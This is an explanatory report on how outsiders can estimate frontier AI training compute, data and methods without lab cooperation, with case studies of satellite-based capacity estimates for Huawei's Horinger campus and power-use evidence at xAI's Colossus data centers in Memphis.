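# Can outsiders verify how a frontier AI model was trained without the lab's cooperation?

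## What there is to verify, and what an outsider can see

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The few companies that train these models mostly don't disclose how much computing power a model took, which data went into it or which methods their engineers used. An outsider is anyone who wants to check such facts without access to the developer's staff, records, code or machines, and can be a newspaper, a competitor, a ministry or a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders work from satellite images of data centers, electricity use, chip sales, published files and the behavior of the finished model.

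Companies have been publishing less, so outsiders have to infer more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies in the index, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems.

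### How developers make a model

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit influences the next. Training sets these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and filter text, images and other data. During pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

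In post-training, engineers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct, as in mathematics and coding. Post-training has traditionally needed much less computing than pre-training and much more human labor. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. One shortcut is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

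Training produces a file of weights. Some developers publish the file, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download and inspect it. Others keep the file and sell access to the model, usually through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests while the model stays on the company's machines.

### Compute, data and procedure

An outsider may want to know how much compute the developer used to train the model, what data it used, or what procedure it followed. Some of these are much easier to observe from outside than others.

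Compute leaves more physical evidence than data or training procedure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that large-scale training is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs big clusters of machines, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Including a particular book in the training set doesn't change how the data center looks or how much electricity it uses. Any trace of the book would be in the model's weights and output. Procedure includes whether a company distilled its model from a competitor's and what it rewarded during reinforcement learning, and it can leave almost no physical evidence. For example, fine-tuning on 1,000 borrowed examples would be undetectable in the power draw of any large data center. An outsider could therefore measure a model's compute perfectly and still not know where its data came from.

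### Two formulas for training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. There are two standard ways to estimate it. One counts the work that the training required:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the chips do roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for every active parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many current models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token.

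The formula leaves out a small amount of computation that grows with the length of the texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

The other formula counts what the hardware could have done:

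training compute = chips × time × top speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60%. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs. Top speed depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An Nvidia H100 reaches close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones.

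Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's ImageGPT model. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for a day, but did not state the number format. Epoch assumed 16 bits, because a major company was training the model and the year was 2020, which gives a top speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip. It also assumed 30% utilization. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The estimate is fairly good even though two of its inputs are assumptions, because neither could be wrong by very much.

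Erben and colleagues report that the two formulas usually agree to within a factor of two, even when estimators have to guess some of the inputs. But the formulas fail in different places. The hardware formula counts everything the chips did, including work that a strict definition might exclude, and it misses computation on machines that belong to someone else. The parameter formula requires the estimator to know about each phase of training and add the phases up. There is also no agreed rule for what belongs in the total, such as whether to count the computation a "teacher" model uses to produce examples, so two honest estimators may get different results because they are measuring different things.

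How much of this can an outsider fill in?

| Input | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Readable from the published files | Not public; at best inferred from the model's behavior |
| Training tokens | Only if the developer gives a figure | Only if the developer gives a figure |
| Number and type of chips | Developer's statement, or evidence from sites and chip sales | Evidence from sites and chip sales |
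| Training time | Developer's statement, or loose limits from release dates | Loose limits from release dates |
| Top speed per chip | Manufacturer's data sheet, given the chip and number format | The same |
| Utilization | Assumed from comparable runs | Assumed from comparable runs |

Open weights let outsiders determine one factor in one of the two formulas, but they do not make the training open. In the index by Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, average 30 out of 100, below the mean for all companies.

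For closed models, the best evidence often concerns a company's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million at the end of 2025, though that estimate is less certain. How much Google's and Meta's AI labs have is unclear, because the parent companies own huge numbers of chips and use them for many purposes. The OpenAI figure is the firmest of these, but it starts from a number that OpenAI itself disclosed, the total power capacity of its data centers. A company's stock of chips also sets only an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run, because the same chips serve customers and run experiments.

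When no other evidence is available, Epoch AI estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the closed model's compute from its score. This works best among models built in similar ways. A developer with better data or methods gets a higher score from the same compute, so the curve overestimates the compute it used.

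Epoch grades its training compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, with each grade intended as a 90% range. Its figure for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, is in the widest grade. If a hypothetical model had an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that grade, the range would run from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26. That is too wide to determine whether the model exceeds a legal threshold of 10^25, though the estimate would still be useful for charting industry trends.

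### Who is looking, and whose help counts

The public has the least evidence. It can use commercial satellite images, building permits, company accounts, published weights, and whatever a paying customer can learn through the API. A rival company has all of that plus its own experience of training similar models. It also has its own customer logs, which are useful if it suspects that somebody has been harvesting its model's answers.

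A regulator that has not yet used its legal powers sees little more than the public does. Once it orders a developer to produce documents, it is no longer an outsider, because the developer is then cooperating, even if reluctantly.

Foreign states can see more than other outsiders. They have what arms control specialists call national technical means, a state's own tools for watching another state without its help, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these tools alone for verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the Soviet side had objected to inspections on its soil, so the agreements of the early 1970s were verified with satellites, overflight photography,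 seismographs and intelligence work. For AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using infrared and other imagery to find undeclared data centers, and electricity-grid data obtained through espionage.

The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging, because a missile silo is itself what a treaty limits, while a data center is only a place where a forbidden training run might happen. From above, a data center looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six approaches to checking compliance. It describes only national intelligence as possibly feasible for one country alone, and calls its effectiveness unclear. It treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six.

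Third parties also hold evidence. A chipmaker knows what it sold and to whom, and a utility knows how much electricity a site draws. Cloud providers, which rent out machines, hold billing and performance data that Erben and colleagues think could show whether a customer ran a large training job and put an upper limit on its size. An investigator can get all of this without the lab's consent, but still needs the third party to cooperate, either willingly or because the law requires it. A cloud provider's help is worth less when the provider and the lab belong to the same company. Whistleblowers are harder to classify, since they act against the lab's wishes but rely on access the lab gave them.

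### Signs, estimates and proof

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. By that standard, almost any relevant evidence helps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses a stricter standard, under which one party must be able to attest to what another did.

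An outsider can detect a sign, such as a new building with far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs, and can estimate a quantity, such as the number of chips inside, with a margin of error. Proving a breach takes much more. There has to be a rule, the estimate has to exceed the limit by more than its margin of error, and the evidence has to tie the activity to a particular developer and model and rule out innocent explanations. Erben and colleagues are cautious about inferring a breach even when a regulator has the developer's own figures. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, they would treat only an implausibly large mismatch, more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. They also concede that comparing estimates would not expose a developer who falsified the underlying numbers consistently.

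Any test for violations can produce false positives, which flag someone who did nothing wrong, and false negatives, which clear someone who did. How likely a flag is to be correct depends on both error rates and on the often forgotten base rate, which is how common violations are.

Suppose that there are 1,000 models and that 10 of them break some rule. A test flags 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. That sounds fairly accurate. It will flag 9 of the 10 violators, and it will also flag 99 of the 990 innocent models. Of 108 flagged models, 9 are guilty, so a flag is right about 8% of the time. In general:

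share of flags that are right = (v × h) / (v × h + (1 − v) × f)

where v is the share of violators, h the rate at which the test catches them and f the rate of false alarms. If half of the models were violators, the same test would be right 90% of the time.

A second test of the same quality helps, provided its errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag about 18 of the 108 models again, 8 correctly and 10 wrongly, so a double flag would be right 45% of the time. In practice the errors are often related. For example, if two estimates of a data center's computing power start from the same guess about the type of chip, a wrong guess will make both wrong.

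The base rate matters more for some questions than for others. Few organizations can run training at the largest scale, so someone searching for oversized runs has a short list of organizations to check. Someone testing whether hundreds of thousands of books were in a training set can't narrow the search this way, and even a low rate of false alarms will produce many of them.

### Showing that something did not happen

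One good trace can show that a training run took place or that a certain text was in the data. To show that the run didn't happen or the text wasn't used, an outsider would have to look everywhere a trace could be and be sure of recognizing it. Baker and colleagues divide the job of ruling out undeclared AI computing into accounting for the use of every known AI data center and establishing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Satellite images can help an outsider somewhat in looking for hidden sites, but accounting for what known machines did each week requires records or instruments inside the building. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that advances in distributed training have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities, so scattered chips are also becoming harder to dismiss.

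Finding no violation is some evidence of compliance, and how much depends on how good the search was. In the example above, 892 models pass the test and 1 of them is a violator, so a pass cuts the chance that a model is a violator from 1% to about 0.1%. If the test caught only 30% of violators, with the same rate of false alarms, 898 models would pass and 7 of them would be violators, so a pass would cut the chance only to about 0.8%. Likewise, a model that cannot recite a novel may never have trained on it, or may have trained on it once among trillions of tokens and kept nothing a tester could recognize.

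## Huawei's Horinger data center measured from satellite images

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity running there at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world. It also roughly matches the capacity of the world's largest AI data center in August 2024, according to figures from Epoch AI, which published the Horinger estimate.

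Cottier and Bye had no chip count to start from, so they estimated the computers' electrical power from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used that power to estimate the number and speed of the chips. The site suited this method because it is enormous, its owner is known, and its chips almost certainly come from one company.

### Finding the campus

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes behind its database of AI data centers, describes how its analysts find sites. They start from company announcements, news, other databases and social media posts. Sometimes they find one data center while looking for another. For example, a search for a Meta site in Ohio turned up Amazon and Microsoft buildings. If they know only the county, they search satellite images by hand. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there, found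 likely buildings and matched them to a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

The analysts tell a data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for a combination of cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. American substations usually stand in the open on a grey slab, while Chinese ones often sit inside a plain rectangular building and are recognizable only by the cables coming out.

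Finding Horinger was easier, because the Chinese authorities publicize it. A national plan steers investment in computing toward ten clusters, and Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* lists Horinger among them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the database entry for the campus, dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, after an official ceremony. Images also show that villages were cleared to make room. So the case is a good test of whether outsiders can measure a known site, though not of whether they could find a secret one.

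### Leaving out the North zone

The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings. The cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw, because practically all the electricity they use becomes heat that has to be removed from the building. Estimating computing power from floor area would give similar figures per building in all three zones, regardless of their cooling capacity.

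A current Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That power turns into heat, so AI servers need much more cooling. In the South zone, the roofs have many cooling towers and chillers. Of two buildings shown in an image of the North zone, one has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the other has no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings were unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left them out.

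The North zone's cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that the builders were still installing it. The zone may still hold some AI servers spread thinly among ordinary ones, and the estimate would miss them, but so little cooling can't support many. Excluding the North zone left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South.

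### From fans to megawatts

The analysts then estimated how much heat the equipment on those four buildings could remove. The relevant units are cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, and air-cooled chillers, which blow it away with a row of fans on top. Epoch AI fitted statistical relationships to manufacturers' published specifications for hundreds of these products, so an analyst can estimate a unit's capacity in megawatts from the number of fans, their diameter, and the unit's floor space, as measured in an image. Counting fans requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better, which the group buys from commercial satellite companies.

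Two formulas turn the capacity of a unit into the power of a site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling system must also remove from lighting and power supplies, which makes its capacity somewhat larger than the IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the total power a facility uses to the power its computers use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence for another figure.

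The model's best result is for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From those figures, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document for the site lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

For the four buildings at Horinger, the same model gave 286 MW of IT power.

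### How far the cooling model can be trusted

Epoch AI has obtained a building's true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had only a less direct reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two either way, because the same cooling unit can run at different operating points. Based on further analysis, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 286 MW, that range is roughly 200 to 400 MW.

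This record is good, but it slightly overstates the model's accuracy. According to a footnote in the *Methodology*, the largest error was higher before the analysts tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model is usually more accurate on the data used to tune it than on new cases. The database also consists mostly of American sites, and there is less to check the model against in China.

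The range of 77% to 118% also holds only if the analyst has correctly identified the type of cooling. When Epoch AI first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. An error that large is easy to notice, but if the mistake had inflated the figure by only half, the result might have looked reasonable and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the images.

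The best protection is a second source that doesn't depend on the images. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for each building's power, including direct reports of capacity and estimates from its own cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147. American builders have to file for air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the filings often state the number and size of the generators. The database entry for Horinger cites no such permits and relies on images, the cooling model, company disclosures and what is known about the supply of chips.

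### Which buildings were running

A finished building may sit idle for months while technicians install the servers. Cottier and Bye first required that a building look complete from outside, with its cooling, generators and parking lots in place and no construction going on, and then looked for signs of activity.

An image from March 2026 appears to show water vapor condensed above some of Building 1's cooling towers, which is one sign that the building was operating. In an image from the same day, Building 4 had no vapor and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not yet count it as fully operational. The same-day comparison is useful because vapor is easiest to see in cold air, and its absence on a warm day would prove little.

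The other sign was colored "ghosts" around the blades of some fans on three buildings. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a fan that turns between those moments leaves ghosts in the image. Building 4 also had cars parked out front.

Epoch AI combines these observations into a timeline. The last two columns give the total for the site once the building is running.

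| Building | Zone | Running by | Evidence | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | Moving fans, later water vapor | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | Moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice of completion in September, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 |
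| 6 | South | February 2028 (forecast) | Under construction in August 2026 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

A turning fan is good evidence that there is heat to remove, but not of how much, and a building at a tenth of its capacity might produce the same ghosts as a full one. The entry draws on seven high-resolution images, so most of what happened between June 2025 and August 2026 went unobserved. Building 5 accounts for 83 of the 170 MW, about twice as much as Building 1 or Building 4, so a mistake about its cooling or status would change the total more than a mistake about either of them.

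### From megawatts to chips

The timeline's four complete buildings total 216 MW, though their cooling could support 286 MW. The total is lower because Epoch AI assumes some racks are empty and multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider development district, the Horinger New Area. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the district's average. If every rack in the three running buildings were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

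In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) complain that reports keep citing high vacancy rates for Chinese data centers, and they call the idea that "China is empty" a lazy assumption. They base their own count, made for the research firm SemiAnalysis, on data about individual buildings.

To turn power into a number of chips, Epoch AI divides by the power that each chip needs together with its share of everything around it:

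number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and memory. IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. For servers that Nvidia did not make, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of an Nvidia system. At Horinger, this gives about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip.

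The formula requires the type of chip, which satellite images don't show. Cottier and Bye inferred it from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They concluded that Building 1 likely holds both the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and that the other buildings likely hold only the 910C. The three running buildings would then hold about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B.

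The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit top speed per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

H100-equivalents are calculated by dividing a chip's top speed by the H100's 8-bit top speed. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, so 105,000 of them equal roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. The older chips add little.

Cottier and Bye checked the result against the supply of chips. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them by August. That share is believable for one of the largest sites in the country, but the test is weak because half or twice as many chips would also have seemed believable. The check is also not fully independent, because they had already used the same sales data to determine the type of chip.

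The final interval, 36,000 to 141,000, runs from less than half the central estimate to about 1.7 times it. Errors in the cooling model alone would give a narrower interval. If a factor of 1.4 covers 80% of cases, a factor of about 1.5 should cover 90%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the uncertainty has to come from later steps, probably from empty racks and the type of chip.

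Epoch AI's forecast for the campus shows how much the type of chip matters when estimating computing capacity from power. Building 5 added 83 MW and 40,000 H100-equivalents. Building 6, which is due to get Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who assumed that Building 6 had as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as Building 5 would overestimate its capacity by more than 70%. The unit counts only 8-bit arithmetic, so the newer chip may be better in ways it doesn't measure.

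Several of these inputs come from Huawei or Chinese officials, including the speed of the chips, the share of racks in use and the completion of Building 2. The investigation could use them without Huawei's cooperation, but a company that wanted to mislead outsiders could publish false numbers. Only the parts of the estimate based on images would be safe from that.

### What the campus could train

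Site capacity can go into the hardware formula for training compute once an outsider assumes a training time and a utilization. As an illustration, suppose that every chip in the three running buildings works on one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% of its 8-bit top speed:

81,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The result ranges from 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP across the 90% interval for capacity. The central estimate is about eleven times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

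This figure is a ceiling on what the site could do under those assumptions. It doesn't estimate any real training run, because the images don't show what ran. With 50% utilization and 150 days, the ceiling would be about 10^27. If the developer had to train with 16-bit numbers, it would fall by roughly half. This is a real possibility because Epoch AI's measure accepts a chip's speed on 8-bit integers, whereas training generally uses floating-point numbers.

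An outsider can use such a ceiling to refute some claims. Suppose somebody claimed that a model trained entirely at Horinger had already used 10^28 FLOP. A run of that size would take almost two years, even at the top of the capacity interval and with 60% utilization. Building 5 was still unfinished in mid-May 2026, so the three buildings can't have been running together for more than about seven months, and an outsider could reject the claim with some confidence. Dated images also help check claims about older models. Until spring 2026 only Building 1 was running, and it could have performed about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

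A smaller run of 10^25 FLOP, the legal threshold mentioned earlier, would take the three buildings about two and a half days at 30% utilization, and less than a week even at the low end of the capacity interval. The site could therefore have completed dozens of such runs since August, or none.

The chips at Horinger may well have been used for something other than training. Huawei's documentation lists "hypernode" servers at the campus, which the company designed both for training large models and for inference, or running finished models for users. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is building a data center, also in Inner Mongolia, where it plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips, more than Horinger has now. According to people familiar with the plan, DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. An exact count of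 those chips would give a high upper limit on training compute even if none of them were ever used for training.

Huawei's chips may also be unable to handle the largest training jobs. According to Tom's Hardware, a Huawei-led team reported post-training DeepSeek models of 1.6 trillion parameters on 910C chips, but this doesn't demonstrate pre-training. The article also cites an earlier report that DeepSeek could not complete a single successful training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips. H100-equivalents compare chips by their theoretical peak speeds, so a cluster that keeps failing mid-run can do less training than the formula suggests, and satellite images can't show how much less.

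### Unknown tenants and missing sites

Even a correct measurement of a data center doesn't identify the developer who uses it. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many customers. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents and describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. Users of American sites can also be hard to identify, because AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. To attribute a training run to a developer, an outsider would need contracts, leaks or other evidence beyond satellite images.

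The cooling model also depends on equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that a large data center's massive chillers are hard to hide, which seems right for most of the biggest sites. But the model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

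The database is also missing some sites. It started in November 2025 with 13 American data centers, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI estimates the world total from chip sales.

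Most of the missing capacity is probably not deliberately hidden. The analysts look for the largest sites first and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. They may never hear of obscure sites, and many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. But the reason a site is missing makes little difference to someone trying to locate all the chips.

The gaps are harder to judge in China. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. The four buildings at Horinger would be about 1% of that capacity, though much of the rest is not for AI. Public maps can be unreliable too. Architecture of Territory's *The Production of Cloud* (2026) documents blurred satellite images over data centers in the Zhangjiakou cluster near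 Beijing, and street maps there that don't line up with the ground. Commercial images may avoid the blurring, but an analyst first has to know which sites to look at.

Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, VNET Bayin Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. That supports their description of Horinger as probably one of the largest in China, but it doesn't rule out a larger one. The interval for the database's coverage implies that 20% to 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites the database doesn't include.

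## Power use at the Colossus data centers in Memphis

The Horinger estimate gives the most that a site's machines could do. A site's electricity use can also show whether the machines are running, and roughly how hard. Outsiders have collected an unusual amount of evidence about electricity use at the two Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, built them to train its chatbot, Grok. Most of the people who gathered the evidence were worried about air pollution rather than AI. The local grid couldn't deliver enough power in time, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines, which are large, loud and hot.

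### Thermal images of Colossus 1

xAI began installing turbines at the first site soon after announcing it in June 2024. Residents noticed them, and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group, asked the county health department for the permits. The department had none, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That April, photographs from a flight arranged by SELC showed 35.

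The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. An idle turbine looks much like a running one in an ordinary photograph, so SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines emitting heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). Turbines stay warm for a while after they shut down, but for the mayor to be right, 18 of them would have to have stopped shortly before the plane arrived.

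The thermal images don't show how much power each turbine was producing, so outsiders have to use the turbines' rated output, which again gives only a maximum. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after SELC gave notice of a lawsuit in June 2025. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, later counted 12 turbines in satellite images, each rated at about 16.5 MW. Together with 300 MW from the grid, they could supply roughly 500 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 MW. Adding the group's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead brings the whole facility to about 476 MW, which is close to the 500 MW figure.

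### Checking announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares dated images of two sites with official statements about them. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, looked for the same kinds of features as Epoch AI does. These features are recognizable at a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel.

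At Colossus 1, one of the sites, the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. In an image, a third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred that it added another 150 MW. That estimate matches the extra power that the utility said xAI had requested, but the utility's statement came out months before the image, so it wasn't a blind test.

The study also counts 12 turbines in an October 2025 image and concludes that xAI was keeping to its permit for 15. That seems right for Colossus 1. But xAI was setting up turbines that autumn across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, and an image of the first site could not have shown them.

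The other site is a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, which the construction firm Khazna announced in October 2024 with a planned capacity of 100 MW. Khazna said on October 15 that it had broken ground, and a free, low-resolution image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that the foundations were still unfinished. The study finds that the steel was only nearing completion around August.

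Rapid construction in the eighteen days between the April image and the press release can't explain the difference, because images from May and June still show work on the foundations. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also pushed back its schedule, first saying that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and later giving December 2026 for the end of the initial phase.

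Satellite images work well for checking announced construction because building changes a large area of ground and the announcement gives a date to compare with the images. The Federation of American Scientists considers them much less useful for monitoring a finished data center, which changes little from week to week, and suggests that thermal satellites might do better. The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

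### From 239 to 946 megawatts at Colossus 2

SemiAnalysis found no substation or turbines in an early picture of the Colossus 2 site, and the Greater Memphis Chamber had said there would be no turbines in Memphis. SemiAnalysis later traced the power supply to a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven that xAI had bought.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only about 350 MW of cooling. The site reached roughly the size he claimed about five months later.

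SpaceX has since published more precise figures in its S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. False statements in an S-1 can bring legal penalties, which makes it better evidence than a post on social media. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the filing to the construction visible in images:

| Date | Chips added, from the S-1 | Power added, from the S-1 | Total IT power, Epoch AI estimate |
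|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 110,000 GB200 | About 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | 946 MW |

The last column is the running total of the company's figures multiplied by 1.14, apparently to allow for network switches and other equipment outside the servers. The current estimate of 946 MW therefore comes mainly from SpaceX's figures, while the images provide the dates and a check on the size. By June the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply about 900 MW, both within about 10% of the estimate. This check matters most for the June figure, because the filing described that expansion as the next phase and the images are the evidence that SpaceX had built it.

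Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, ranks Colossus 2 second to Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 MW. The gap is much smaller than the margin of error, so the order could easily be reversed.

The turbines at Southaven give a looser limit on power use. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI over 27 unpermitted turbines there. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines by July, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity was then about 1,775 MW, nearly twice the data center's estimated IT power. Some of the difference goes to cooling and some is probably spare capacity.

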